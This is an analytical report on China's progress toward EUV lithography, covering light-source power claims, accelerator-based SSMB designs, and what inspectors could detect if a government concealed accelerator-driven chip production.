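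But much of ASML's progress came from its suppliers. It spent more than 20 years developing light sources with Cymer, which it bought in 2013, and the German laser maker TRUMPF. Zeiss supplied the mirrors. China has to learn to make both while it develops the scanner. Salvaged parts may help it finish one prototype sooner, but it can't build a fleet from them. ASML also improved its machines with help from the world's best chipmakers, while SMIC has no experience with EUV production.

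Secrecy probably slows the work as well. One of Reuters' sources said Huawei keeps its teams isolated and that they don't know what the others are working on. An overlay error might come from a warm mirror, a vibrating stage or a distorted mask. Engineers who can't talk to the people responsible for the other parts will take longer to find the cause.

ASML is also improving its machines. *光刻机巨头CEO，发声* (黄, 2026) reports that ASML plans to raise throughput from 230 to 260 wafers an hour with a new model in 2027. The company sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. ASML's progress makes it harder for a Chinese company to compete with it, but not for China to produce its own EUV chips.

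### Forecasts of Chinese EUV

Beijing's date of 2028 and the sources' date of 2030 are both for working chips from the prototype, which could mean a handful of test chips. China could make these in secret, so if it announced nothing in 2028, that wouldn't show it had failed. The most useful evidence before then would be about overlay, the alignment of one chip layer with another. If the machine still couldn't align two layers by the end of 2027, China would be very unlikely to meet the 2028 target, because each pass through a fab takes three months and the engineers would have time for only about four attempts in sequence. A second prototype with Chinese optics would be a good reason to expect chips before 2030.

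Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that South Korean experts doubt China can develop a commercially usable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies to lift export controls. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed projects need to show results and attract funding. These motives fit the light source that the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited in Shanghai better than they fit the Shenzhen prototype, whose engineers worked under false names to keep the project secret. However, a deliberate leak could serve the same purpose, and American Affairs cites selective leaks as one reason Chinese progress is hard to assess.

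Ahn's technical argument, which doesn't depend on China's motives, is that even ASML could not build an EUV machine without Zeiss. A set of Chinese mirrors with independently measured errors near 0.2 nm should therefore change his mind more than another light source would. Evidence that a source, mirrors and stages had run together for weeks instead of hours should also help persuade him.

The text of Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* applies UBS's comparison to Chinese lithography tools in general, and mostly discusses immersion DUV. Because the headline mentions EUV, UBS is often quoted as saying that Chinese EUV is where ASML was in 2004. The UBS analyst, Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, wrote only that "they seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004". Applied to EUV, this would imply commercial production in about 2040, but he didn't make that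 forecast.

Better evidence on immersion scanners would change the UBS estimate first. Tom's Hardware says that real deliveries usually leave traces in procurement and acceptance records, component orders, job advertisements and scientific papers, and it found none for SMEE's immersion scanner. If Aishengna's machines began to leave such traces in 2027, analysts would have reason to think China was past the 2004 level. That would make a Chinese EUV scanner somewhat more likely, since some of the same engineers and suppliers might work on both, but it wouldn't show that China had solved the mirror problem.

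ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has been consistently sceptical of China's progress. In April 2025, soon after the prototype was reportedly completed, he said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. Either ASML didn't know about the machine or Fouquet didn't think it changed much. In October 2026, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), he said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress, lacked drive and posed no competitive threat. He knows the technology very well, but he also has an interest in reassuring shareholders.

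The warning about the MATCH Act from Fouquet's finance chief, also reported in Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, is compatible with this if Chinese toolmakers lack drive because their customers can still buy from ASML. Orders would test this for DUV, since Fouquet would be among the first to know if Chinese fabs began choosing domestic immersion scanners over ASML's. He would get no such signal about EUV, because ASML has no Chinese EUV customers.

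Outsiders might instead learn of Chinese EUV production from the processor in a new phone. Firms such as TechInsights routinely cut these processors open, and a very fine wiring layer printed in one EUV exposure would lack the alternating gap widths that multi-patterning tends to leave. But they would see this only after a fab had been using EUV for months, and perhaps never if the fab made AI chips only for the state.

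## Chinese EUV light sources and the power they need

The number of wafers an EUV scanner can print in an hour depends heavily on the power of its light source. Nobody has published the power of the Shenzhen prototype's source. Tom's Hardware mentions separate reports that Chinese engineers built a prototype around an intercepted source from ASML's subsidiary Cymer. If that prototype is the Shenzhen machine, its power would be little evidence of what sources China can make itself. Three Chinese teams have built their own sources, but the figures reported for them are hard to compare with ASML's because they often refer to light at a different point in the machine.

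### Two ways to make EUV light

To get enough light at 13.5 nm, engineers heat tin or xenon into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. These charged atoms, called ions, emit EUV light along with many other wavelengths. The scanner's mirrors reflect only a band about 0.27 nm wide, so light outside that band is useless.

ASML produces EUV light from laser-produced plasma. A generator shoots about 60,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse reshapes each droplet so that it absorbs the next pulse better, and a much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser turns it into plasma. A curved mirror, called the collector, gathers part of the light and focuses it at the entrance to the scanner's optics, a point called the intermediate focus.

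A discharge source heats the plasma with an electric current instead. Zhao, Xu and colleagues built one at the Harbin Institute of Technology and describe it in *13.5 nm Extreme Ultraviolet Light Source Based on Discharge Produced Xe Plasma* (2018). A small current first ionises xenon gas in a ceramic tube 5 mm wide, which makes the next step more stable. A pulse of about 15,000 amperes then runs along the tube for roughly a tenth of a microsecond. The magnetic field around this current squeezes the plasma towards the centre of the tube, which is called a Z-pinch. The plasma heats up until collisions have stripped ten electrons from many of the xenon atoms, and those ions emit at 13.5 nm. This light is weaker if the squeeze is too gentle and the atoms lose only eight or nine electrons, or if it is too violent and they lose eleven.

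Tin converts more energy into EUV light than xenon, but it is solid at room temperature, so a tin discharge source needs a laser to vaporise some of it first. *Discharge-produced plasma extreme ultraviolet (EUV) source and ultra high vacuum chamber* (2014) describes a laboratory version that runs for 17 hours on one load of tin. A magnetic field and a trap spinning 100 times a second keep the tin off its mirrors. According to IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence*, discharge sources are in theory cheaper and more compact than laser sources but have historically been less stable at high power. One reason is that the electrodes are right next to the plasma, and a larger current heats and erodes them faster.

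### Conversion efficiency and the intermediate focus

Conversion efficiency measures how well a laser source turns laser light into useful EUV light. *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (2022) defines it as

$$\text{conversion efficiency} = \frac{\text{EUV power in the useful band, emitted into the half-sphere facing the laser}}{\text{laser power}}$$

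With a conversion efficiency of 5%, a 20 kW laser would produce 1,000 W of useful light at the plasma. Conversion efficiency doesn't include the electricity that the laser wastes. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) treats that loss as being as critical as conversion efficiency to the source's overall efficiency. Carbon dioxide lasers turn about 3% of their electricity into light, while some solid-state lasers turn 10–15% into light.

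Conversion efficiency also doesn't include the EUV light lost after it leaves the plasma. The collector catches only some of the light and absorbs part of that, and debris shields block more. Zhao and colleagues cite a commercial xenon source from XTREME Technologies that emitted 35 W into a half-sphere but would deliver only 3.5 W at intermediate focus if the optics collected 10%. Laser sources can deliver a larger share because they have no electrodes blocking the light. ASML quotes power at intermediate focus, so a company that quotes it at the plasma will report a much higher number for the same source.

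ASML introduced sources of about 250 W for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. Its strongest production source now delivers 600 W and powers its newest scanners, which have a larger aperture, according to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026). Many older scanners have weaker sources. ASML has also reached 1,000 W with a source that is not yet a product, partly by raising the droplet rate to 100,000 a second. The energy per droplet is 10 millijoules both for 600 W at the old rate and for 1,000 W at the new one, so the extra droplets could account for the whole gain.

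Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for its EUV light source, said the 1,000 W result was "not a parlor trick" that worked only briefly (CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026)). He also said the source met the conditions customers require (Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*). A source can reach high power for a few minutes and still be useless in a fab. Japan's Gigaphoton, for example, reached 118 W in a ten-minute test in late 2014, but ASML's production scanners use Cymer's sources.

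### How long it takes to expose a wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². If the resist needs 30 millijoules of EUV light per square centimetre, a reasonable round figure, exposing the whole wafer takes about 21 joules. Most of the light never gets that far. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four mirrors that direct light onto the mask and six that project the pattern onto the wafer. If each reflects 65%, the share that arrives is

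$$0.65^{10} \approx 0.013$$

At 1.3%, a 250 W source puts 3.25 W on the wafer and needs 6.5 seconds to deliver 21 joules. The same calculation for other sources gives:

| Power at intermediate focus | Exposure time per wafer |
|---|---|
| 600 W | 2.7 seconds |
| 250 W | 6.5 seconds |
| 15 W | 1.8 minutes |
| 5 W | 5.4 minutes |
| 0.1 W | 4.5 hours |

Shintake's formula leaves out the reflection from the mask. Including it at 65% reduces the share of light that reaches the wafer to 0.9% and makes every exposure about 50% longer. If every surface reflected 70%, the share would be about 2%.

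Real scanners take longer than the times in the table because they also have to align the wafer and move it between exposures. ASML's current scanners process about 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. Zhao and colleagues give a more demanding benchmark from earlier machines, which needed more than 200 W to process 100 wafers an hour. At that rate each wafer takes 36 seconds, of which the formula accounts for only 8. With a very weak source, however, the scanner spends nearly all its time exposing the wafer, so throughput falls almost in proportion to power.

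Published accounts disagree about how much power an EUV light source needs for commercial production. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) dates commercial viability to 2018, when reliable light sources passed 125 W, but Tom's Hardware says that 125–150 W was far from enough for high-volume production.

### Lin Nan's solid-state laser

Lin Nan, the former ASML scientist, leads a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics that wants to replace the carbon dioxide laser with a smaller solid-state one. For *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics of 1 μm Laser-Excited Solid Sn* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025), the team fired a 1-micrometre laser at solid tin and varied the intensity. As intensity increased, conversion efficiency rose fivefold to a peak of 3.42%, then fell.

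The team made the measurement itself, using an energy meter it had calibrated with data from China's National Synchrotron Radiation Laboratory. The result appeared in a scientific journal and is the best documented of the three Chinese claims. But the result is a ratio at the plasma, and it doesn't show how much power a continuously running source would deliver.

Tom's Hardware compares the 3.42% conversion efficiency of Lin's source with the roughly 5.5% that it says a commercial source needs. To produce 1,000 W at the plasma, Lin's source would need a 29 kW laser, while a source with 5.5% efficiency would need an 18 kW laser. Lin's source could still use less electricity. If its solid-state laser turned 10% of its electricity into light, the overall efficiency would be 0.34%, compared with 0.17% for a 5.5% source whose carbon dioxide laser turned 3% of its electricity into light.

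The solid target is a bigger problem than the efficiency. A production source needs fresh tin for every pulse, tens of thousands of times a second. A laser soon digs a crater in a solid block and throws off far more tin than the source needs, which would coat the collector. The team would have to switch to droplets or something similar, which might change the efficiency. Gigaphoton was already getting 4.2% efficiency and 92 W of output from droplets in 2014, according to Laser Focus World's *Gigaphoton achieves 92W EUV light source output at 4.2 percent CE* (2014).

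A drawback of the shorter laser wavelength is that it creates a denser plasma, which reabsorbs some of its own EUV light. Hu and colleagues saw the resulting dip in the spectrum near 13.5 nm. *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* reports simulations in which the best wavelength was near 4 micrometres, between those of Lin's laser and ASML's. Lin's team has since tried combining two laser wavelengths with an adjustable delay, as Wang, Hu and colleagues describe in *Characteristics of extreme ultraviolet emissions from interaction between delay-adjustable dual-wavelength laser*.

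Asia Times quotes a Chinese writer saying that Lin's design avoids ASML's "rare-gas discharge route" and more than 2,000 of its patents. ASML's production sources fire lasers at tin, as Lin's does, and don't use that route, so the patent claim rests on a wrong description of ASML's technology.

### The Harbin discharge source

Tom's Hardware credits Zhao Yongpeng's group at Harbin with "around 100W" from a laser-assisted discharge source. It doesn't cite a paper or say at what point in the light path the group measured this. The group's 2018 paper reports about 1.4 W into a half-sphere and an estimated 100 milliwatts at intermediate focus, a thousandth of the press figure. Somebody may have misread milliwatts as watts. The 100 W could also refer to a later machine, because the 2018 prototype used xenon and had no laser. Without a published measurement, the 100 W figure isn't evidence that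 Harbin has a powerful source.

The 2018 prototype was far from production quality. Its output varied by ±26%. It fired 1,000 times a second, and at that rate the current dropped, the discharge became unstable and electronic parts wore out quickly. Its collector had ten nested mirrors with a nickel-phosphorus surface, which the team polished by hand to a roughness of 4.1 nm. However, the team had designed the machine for testing masks and optics, which requires much less power than a scanner does. The team chose xenon because a gas makes the source simpler and cheaper.

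In the forum post *How China's award-winning EUV breakthrough sidesteps US chip ban!*, Barnsley reproduces a press report that Zhao's project won first prize in a provincial innovation competition. The prize doesn't verify the light source's power either. If the group had 100 W at intermediate focus, that would be well above the 40 W that Cymer demonstrated in 2013. If it had 100 W at the plasma and collected a tenth, it would have 10 W, about what ASML's demonstration machines had in 2007.

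### Langdao Silex's prototype

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a laser-produced plasma source at an industry fair on 14 October 2026, according to 배's *中 EUV 광원 시제품 국산화율 90%…양산까지 3~5년*. The company grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024. HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷？* reports that the company's investors include a fund linked to SMIC. Langdao didn't switch the source on at the fair.

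Langdao says its source has a 1,000 W laser, a conversion efficiency above 2% and an EUV output above 15 W, and can run for more than 100 hours. No outsider has confirmed these figures, and Langdao hasn't disclosed where it measured the 15 W. Tom's Hardware presumes it was at the plasma, and the company's own figures support this. A 1,000 W laser at 2% efficiency produces 20 W at the plasma, so three-quarters of that light would have to get through for 15 W to reach intermediate focus. An EUV mirror coating reflects at most about 70%, and no collector catches all the light, so delivering 15 W there would require an efficiency well above 2%. If between a tenth and a third of the 15 W got through (an assumed range), 1.5–5 W would reach intermediate focus, and that is the figure to compare with ASML's 600 W.

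Langdao's published figures are inconsistent as they stand. The company gives a plasma diameter of 60 micrometres and a brightness of 100 W per square millimetre per steradian (the unit of solid angle), but a plasma of that size and brightness would emit only about 2 W into a half-sphere. The company may have measured brightness after some of the optics or at a lower power setting.

Staff at Langdao's stand said 90% of the source is domestic, but didn't say whether they were counting parts or value. The other 10% could include something essential, such as the laser. The staff also said commercial production was three to five years away and would require more power and better stability. Langdao's separate high-power design has only passed a proof of principle. Cymer took about six years to get from 11 W to 125–150 W at intermediate focus, and Langdao is probably starting from less than 11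 W.

Ahn Jin-ho, the Korean EUV specialist, told Jo that the Korean company Esol, which makes EUV sources for inspection, could describe its own work in equally impressive terms. Esol has a source and has printed a pattern with it, but Ahn thinks this means little for commercial chip production.

| Source | Reported figure | Where measured | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's team | 3.42% conversion | At the plasma | The team, with a calibrated meter, in a journal paper |
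| Harbin, 2018 | 1.4 W | Into a half-sphere at the plasma | The team, in a journal paper |
| Harbin, 2018 | about 0.1 W | Intermediate focus (estimate) | The team, in a journal paper |
| Harbin, press claim | about 100 W | Not stated | No published check |
| Langdao Silex | over 15 W | Not stated, probably at the plasma | No published check |
| ASML, strongest production source | 600 W | Intermediate focus | Customers can check it through throughput |

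### What a weak source can do

Much of the work needed to develop an EUV scanner doesn't require a powerful source. Engineers can use a weak one to look for defects in masks, measure how mirrors reflect and age, and see how a resist responds. Zhao and colleagues mention a commercial xenon source that emits just over 10 W into a half-sphere and is used for mask inspection. Well-equipped laboratories outside China also use separate test sources. The Dutch research organisation TNO has one from the Japanese company Ushio in its EBL2 test facility (TNO, 2026).

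Weak sources can also print small test patterns. Shintake describes an experimental tool that printed 30 nm lines at Berkeley in 2004 with synchrotron light. Its design field was only 0.6 by 0.2 mm. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a field that small needs 36 microjoules. With the same 1.3% transmission, even Harbin's 0.1 W could deliver that in about 0.03 seconds, if the optics could concentrate the light on that area. Some resist tests need no projection optics. *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024) describes crossing two beams to print very fine lines. The beams have to be coherent (their waves in step), which makes accelerator light more suitable than light from a plasma.

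China's weak sources could therefore help it develop the mirrors, masks and resists that it also lacks. They are poor evidence that a commercial scanner is close, because most would still be too weak for one even with ten times the power, and the increase would bring more heat and debris.

A government that didn't care about cost could do more with a weak source. Scaling down Zhao and colleagues' benchmark gives about 2.5 wafers an hour for a source delivering 5 W at intermediate focus. If the scanner ran 90% of the time and printed only the four finest layers of each wafer, it could handle about 400 wafers a month. Low power alone therefore wouldn't prevent a small secret operation, but nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese source can run at 5 W for months, and the machine would still need good mirrors and accurate stages.

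Better use of the light could lower the power requirement further. Shintake proposes a projector with two mirrors instead of six, and a simpler system for lighting the mask. About 18% of the light would reach the wafer, so 20 W at intermediate focus would be enough for 100 wafers an hour. One version could print lines with a half-pitch of 16 nm, about the same as the tightest wiring on SMIC's N+3 process, but only in a field 10 mm wide. That is too narrow for a single large AI chip, though it could suit smaller chips that a packaging plant joins together. The mirrors would need holes in the middle, which block part of the light that forms the image. Shintake has tested the design only in simulations. If someone built it, an inspector who found a 20 W source would have to examine the optics before ruling out chip production.

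## Accelerator-driven EUV light and whether it could be hidden

A particle accelerator could in principle supply more EUV light than ASML's best production source, without any tin debris. Researchers in Beijing and Shanghai have designed electron rings that would do this, and online rumours have twice claimed that China was already building one. An accelerator is far larger than a plasma source, so it should be harder to hide, but it looks much like the accelerators that many countries run openly for research.

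### How electrons produce EUV light

An electron emits light when a magnet bends its path. In an undulator, a row of magnets with alternating poles, electrons moving at almost the speed of light weave from side to side and send light forwards. Its wavelength is

$$\lambda = \frac{\lambda_u}{2\gamma^2}\left(1 + \frac{K^2}{2}\right)$$

where $\lambda_u$ is the distance over which the magnet pattern repeats, $\gamma$ is the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest (0.511 MeV), and $K$ depends on the strength and spacing of the magnets. Deng, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Micro-Bunching based on Transverse-Longitudinal Coupling*, propose a ring at Tsinghua University's usual design energy of 600 MeV, with magnets that repeat every 1.8 cm. That gives a $\gamma$ of about 1,174 and a $K$ of about 1.46, and the formula then gives 13.5 nm. Ten times the energy would make the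 wavelength a hundred times shorter, which is why X-ray rings run at several thousand MeV.

Electrons in an ordinary ring travel in bunches a few millimetres long. Their light waves are out of step, so the total power rises only in proportion to the number of electrons. If the electrons sat in thin layers one EUV wavelength apart, their waves would add up, and the power would rise with the square of the number:

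$$P \propto N + N^2 b^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of electrons and $b$, the bunching factor, runs from 0 for randomly spread electrons to 1 for perfectly thin layers. *Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source* (Deng, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes Tsinghua's latest design, which has a bunching factor of 0.095 and about a million electrons in each cluster. Those electrons would emit up to 10,000 times as much EUV light as they would if they were randomly spread.

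In a free-electron laser, light travels with the electrons along a long undulator, speeding some up and slowing others down until they gather into layers. This disturbs the beam so much that the machine normally uses each batch of electrons only once. Steady-state microbunching (SSMB) uses an external laser to form the layers in a storage ring, where the same electrons circulate millions of times a second and can emit light on every lap. According to Asia Times, Daniel Ratner and Alexander Chao proposed the idea at Stanford University in 2010. Chao now works on it at Tsinghua.

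### The experiment in Berlin

Tsinghua and two German institutes tested the principle on an existing ring in Berlin, the Metrology Light Source, and published the result in *Nature* in 2021. According to a Tsinghua poster on the EUV Litho website, the ring's circumference is 48 m, the beam energy was 250 MeV and the laser's wavelength was 1,064 nm.

The laser gave some electrons slightly more energy and others slightly less, in a pattern that repeated every 1,064 nm. Electrons with different energies take slightly different times to complete a lap. The team tuned the ring so that an electron with 0.1% more energy than its neighbours shifted by only 0.7 micrometres over the 48 m lap. One lap was just enough for the electrons to gather into clusters less than a micrometre long, which emitted light in step.

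This experiment showed that such fine clusters can form after a full lap of a real ring. But the team used single laser pulses, so it did not show that a laser can maintain the clusters lap after lap, which is the "steady state" in the name. It also did not produce high average power or EUV light, whose wavelength is 79 times shorter than the laser's. A second experiment, published in 2024, supported the theory behind the effect. Dürfeld's press release about that work, *Small powerhouses for very special light*, quotes a description of such developments as "very long-term".

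### The rings that Chinese teams have designed

The circumference usually given for the Tsinghua ring, 100 to 150 m, is poorly sourced. In the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor industry*, Sincho attributes it to one of Deng's papers. The 2024 paper assumes 200 m. At any of these sizes, a circular ring would be only about 30 to 65 m across. *Lattice design of a storage-ring-based light source* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 172.8 m ring that a competing team in Shanghai designed with funding from the city.

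| | Tsinghua, 2024 | Tsinghua, 2026 | Shanghai, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam energy | 600 MeV | 600 MeV | 1,400 MeV |
| Circumference | 200 m (assumed) | not given | 172.8 m |
| Average current | 0.2 A | 0.5 A | 1 A |
| Damping wigglers | 40 m at 6 T | 52 m at 4 T | 23 m at 6.3 T |
| Power the electrons radiate | 68 kW | about 100 kW | 1.1 MW |
| Expected EUV power | 1 kW | 1 kW | several hundred watts |

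The wigglers are strong magnets that make the electrons radiate, and radio-frequency cavities replace the lost energy. This cycle keeps the beam narrow and orderly. Almost all the radiation is at wavelengths a scanner can't use, so the ring radiates roughly 100 kW or more to produce at most 1 kW of EUV light.

In the 2026 Tsinghua design, one laser keeps the electrons in clusters about 250 nm long. Magnets then stretch the clusters, a second laser changes the electrons' energies, and more magnets convert those changes into layers 13.5 nm apart. The layers emit EUV light in an undulator less than 2 m long. A matching set of magnets and a third laser then undo the changes, restoring the original clusters for the next lap. The Shanghai team would instead divert the beam from the ring into a side line, form the layers there, and return the disturbed electrons to the ring to settle.

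Both projects are still designs. On a web page about the Berlin experiment, Tsinghua University quotes Tang Chuanxiang, one of the project's leaders, as hoping to build a dedicated ring in Beijing within five to six years if it was funded. Five years after the experiment, the July 2026 paper gives only example parameters. It also changes the basic scheme. In 2024, Deng and colleagues thought a different way of forming the layers was the most promising, and that all its parameters should be achievable. In 2026, they wrote that electrons scattering off one another made it difficult.

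The new scheme has unsolved problems. The third laser can't perfectly undo the second's effect on the electrons, and the errors affect how much wiggler power the ring needs. The lasers also have to stay synchronized with the arriving electrons to within a small fraction of a wavelength. Two of the lasers need about 1 MW of light circulating between mirrors, which is close to the most anyone has stored this way. The team still has to choose parameters and solve these problems, so it is years from a light source that could run continuously in a fab.

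### Free-electron lasers elsewhere

The best-funded accelerator project for lithography belongs to xLight, a US start-up founded in 2021. It plans to build a free-electron laser outside the fab that would supply light to existing scanners. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a final award of $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York. According to an earlier NIST announcement, xLight plans to start using the prototype in 2028 and to demonstrate it on current EUV scanners. Each installation would measure about 100 m by 50 m, according to Jacobs in *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*.

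xLight's accelerator is straight and would recover energy from its beam. After leaving the undulator, the electrons pass back through the accelerator out of step with its radio waves, so they slow down and give up energy that accelerates the next batch. This matters because the beam carries so much power. At 800 MeV and 10 milliamperes (round numbers for illustration), it would carry 8 MW.

陳 reports in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕* a theoretical output of about 5 kW, which could supply 10 to 20 scanners. Each scanner would get 250–500 W, before any losses in transmission. ASML's chief executive has acknowledged working with xLight on technical demonstrations but called it a long journey. According to a JPMorgan note quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, ASML sees no reason to adopt the technology because its own plasma sources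 keep improving. Tom's Hardware expects free-electron lasers to need a decade or more to compete in real fabs.

An accelerator would solve only the problem of light-source power. China can't assume that ASML will help connect it to a scanner, so China would have to build the scanner too, including the mirrors, stages and masks that also limit the Shenzhen prototype.

### What an outsider could see

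An accelerator-driven fab would have several features that an ordinary fab lacks. A government could bury the accelerator or put it on a science campus, and each choice would hide different things:

| Feature | After burial | On a science campus |
|---|---|---|
| Ring or tunnel | Shape hidden, digging visible for a time | Looks normal |
| Radiation shielding | Hidden from outside | Looks normal |
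| Electricity and cooling | Still present, but modest | Looks normal |
| Radio-frequency equipment | Purchases still traceable | Looks normal |
| Long wigglers and powerful lasers | Purchases still traceable | Unusual to an expert inside |
| Specialist staff | Still traceable | Look normal |
| Chipmaking cleanroom | Air, water and chemical supplies remain | Unusual |

**Construction.** A ring can sit inside a rectangular hall, which is harder to recognise from above than a round building 65 m across, and many warehouses are larger than xLight's planned site. The ring could also be buried. A tunnel 200 m long with a cross-section of 5 by 5 m would produce 5,000 cubic metres of soil, or about 500 lorry loads, which is far less than an underground railway station produces. Satellite images might show the construction work without showing its purpose.

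**Shielding.** Electrons that leave the beam and hit metal produce gamma rays and neutrons, so an accelerator needs thick shielding. However, a storage ring loses few electrons. The Shanghai beam would hold about 800 joules of energy. At the beam lifetime Lu and colleagues calculate, collisions between its electrons would use up that energy in a little over an hour, an average loss of about 0.2 W. Injecting new electrons and sending the beam through the side line would add to the loss, but with proper shielding, detectors outside the site would be unlikely to pick up the radiation. A free-electron laser with an 8 MW beam would be harder to shield, because losing even 0.001% of the beam would release 80 W.

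**Electricity and cooling.** Deng and colleagues estimate that a whole SSMB facility would use several hundred kilowatts. An ASML-type source wouldn't obviously use less. A 600 W source with an overall efficiency of 0.17% at the plasma would need more than 350 kW, even if none of its light were lost on the way to the scanner. The Shanghai ring would need well over 1 MW, but a large fab uses tens of megawatts. Nearly all of an accelerator's power ends up as heat, so its cooling system would be no more conspicuous than its power line. An inspector using electricity bills or thermal images to look for an accelerator would probably miss it.

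The Shanghai ring would use radio-frequency cavities at about 500 MHz, a common choice for research rings, so buying them would reveal little. The wigglers are better evidence. Tsinghua's 2024 design would fill a fifth of the ring's circumference with superconducting wigglers, whereas research rings mostly use that space for magnets that serve experiments. An order for 40 or 50 m of wigglers, together with mirrors that can store a megawatt of laser light, would be hard to explain as routine equipment. Foreign sellers might report such an order, but Chinese sellers probably wouldn't.

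Few people can design such a ring, and the leading Chinese teams have so far published their work in detail. If they stopped publishing but kept hiring, that would be a reason to ask questions. It would be weak evidence on its own, because teams also stop publishing when they lose funding.

The EUV light would have to travel from the ring to the scanner through vacuum pipes, steered by mirrors. Two mirrors that turn the beam sharply would absorb half of it. Mirrors that the light hits at a shallow angle absorb less, but the scanner would still have to be fairly close to the ring. The scanner would also need a cleanroom with filtered air and stable floors, as well as photoresist and a coater track, none of which belongs in a typical physics laboratory.

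A government could still avoid building a whole fab on the campus. Suppose it made 1,000 wafers a month in a fab elsewhere and sent each one to the campus for four EUV exposures. Fabs store wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so this would mean 160 box deliveries a month, or about five a day, which would fit in a van. Transport would add delays and contamination, so a commercial chipmaker would reject the arrangement. A small secret programme might accept it, because the campus would then need only a small cleanroom.

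### Research rings as cover

A government that wanted to hide an EUV ring would do better to call it a research facility than to bury it. Sincho mentions a 240 m Chinese ring from 1991, so a ring of 150 or 200 m would be nothing new. The ring could also have a real scientific purpose. Deng and colleagues want to use SSMB light to study the electronic structure of materials, and China has ordinary reasons to test EUV mirrors and masks.

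An expert inside the building could look at where the light goes. Research rings usually send it down many beamlines to different experiments, where visiting scientists book time and later publish papers on their work. A production ring would send most of its useful light down one or a few beamlines to scanners. Operating hours would be less informative, since research rings also run through the night for weeks at a time.

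The lasers matter even more, because without them the electrons in the 2026 Tsinghua design would emit at random and produce less than a watt of useful EUV light instead of 1 kW. The same building could therefore house a weak research source one day and a powerful lithography source the next. An inspector who measured only the ring and its electron beam would miss the difference. A government could also declare a research ring truthfully and connect it to a cleanroom years later, so a single visit after construction wouldn't be enough.

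### The factory that wasn't at Xiong'an

In September 2023, posts on the Chinese internet claimed that Tsinghua was building an EUV lithography plant around a giant accelerator in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, and included a picture of the supposed site. On 18 September, the China Electronics Engineering Design Institute, which had helped design the facility in the picture, denied the claim. It said the picture showed the High Energy Photon Source (HEPS), a research synchrotron in Beijing's Huairou district (Fan 2023, *China Electronics Engineering Design Institute Denies Country Is Building EUV Lithography Machine Plant*).

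Anyone could have checked this without visiting either site. HEPS is about 1.3 km around, or more than 400 m across, while the Tsinghua ring would be at most about 65 m across. Construction of HEPS began in 2019, before the Berlin team published its result. HEPS also runs at 6,000 MeV, ten times Tsinghua's design energy, because it is built to produce X-rays.

The claim continued to circulate after it was denied. In *China's Chipmaking Breakthrough Too Good to Be True*, published by Caixin on 23 September, Wang explained that the principle of SSMB was real but that practical use was at least 15 to 20 years away. Two days later, the South China Morning Post reported that China was pushing for a factory at Xiong'an, and The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Researchers Develop Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Technology* repeated the report for Korean readers. In *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*,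 from May 2025, Hutcheson quoted a post on X that again described HEPS as an EUV "mega source", supposedly with 1,000 times the power of an ASML machine. He replied that synchrotrons are useful for research but not practical for manufacturing.

The rumour may have had a real starting point. *China plans to build a giant chip factory driven by particle accelerator*, an unsigned web page that seems to copy a press article, says that Pan Zhilong of the Tsinghua team presented the project at a government meeting in Xiong'an in February 2023, and that the team visited the area to choose a site. If so, the rumour combined a real search for a site with a picture of a different machine. The institute's denial settles what the picture showed, but it is weaker evidence about Tsinghua's plans, which the institute may not have known. None of these accounts shows that construction began.

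HEPS was easy to rule out because it was too large and its history was public. A 200 m research ring with the right beam energy would pass the same checks, and outsiders would then need to know what was inside. Repeated false alarms could make them slower to take a correct report seriously, which would benefit a government that was converting a research ring.

### One ring for several scanners

A government evading a treaty could avoid most of these problems by using a scanner with a plasma light source. ASML's scanner and its light source fit inside an ordinary fab, and the much larger Shenzhen prototype reportedly fits on one factory floor. A government would therefore have little reason to build an accelerator for secret production unless its plasma sources stayed too weak or unreliable.

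A ring would also produce far more light than a small programme needs. The Harbin team's paper gives a benchmark of 200 W for 100 wafers an hour, so 1 kW would support about 500 exposures an hour. If each wafer needed four EUV layers and the ring ran 90% of the time, it could supply about 80,000 wafers a month. That figure ignores losses in the pipes, but even half as many wafers would require a very large fab. A secret line might need only about 400 wafers a month, which a 5 W plasma source could expose.

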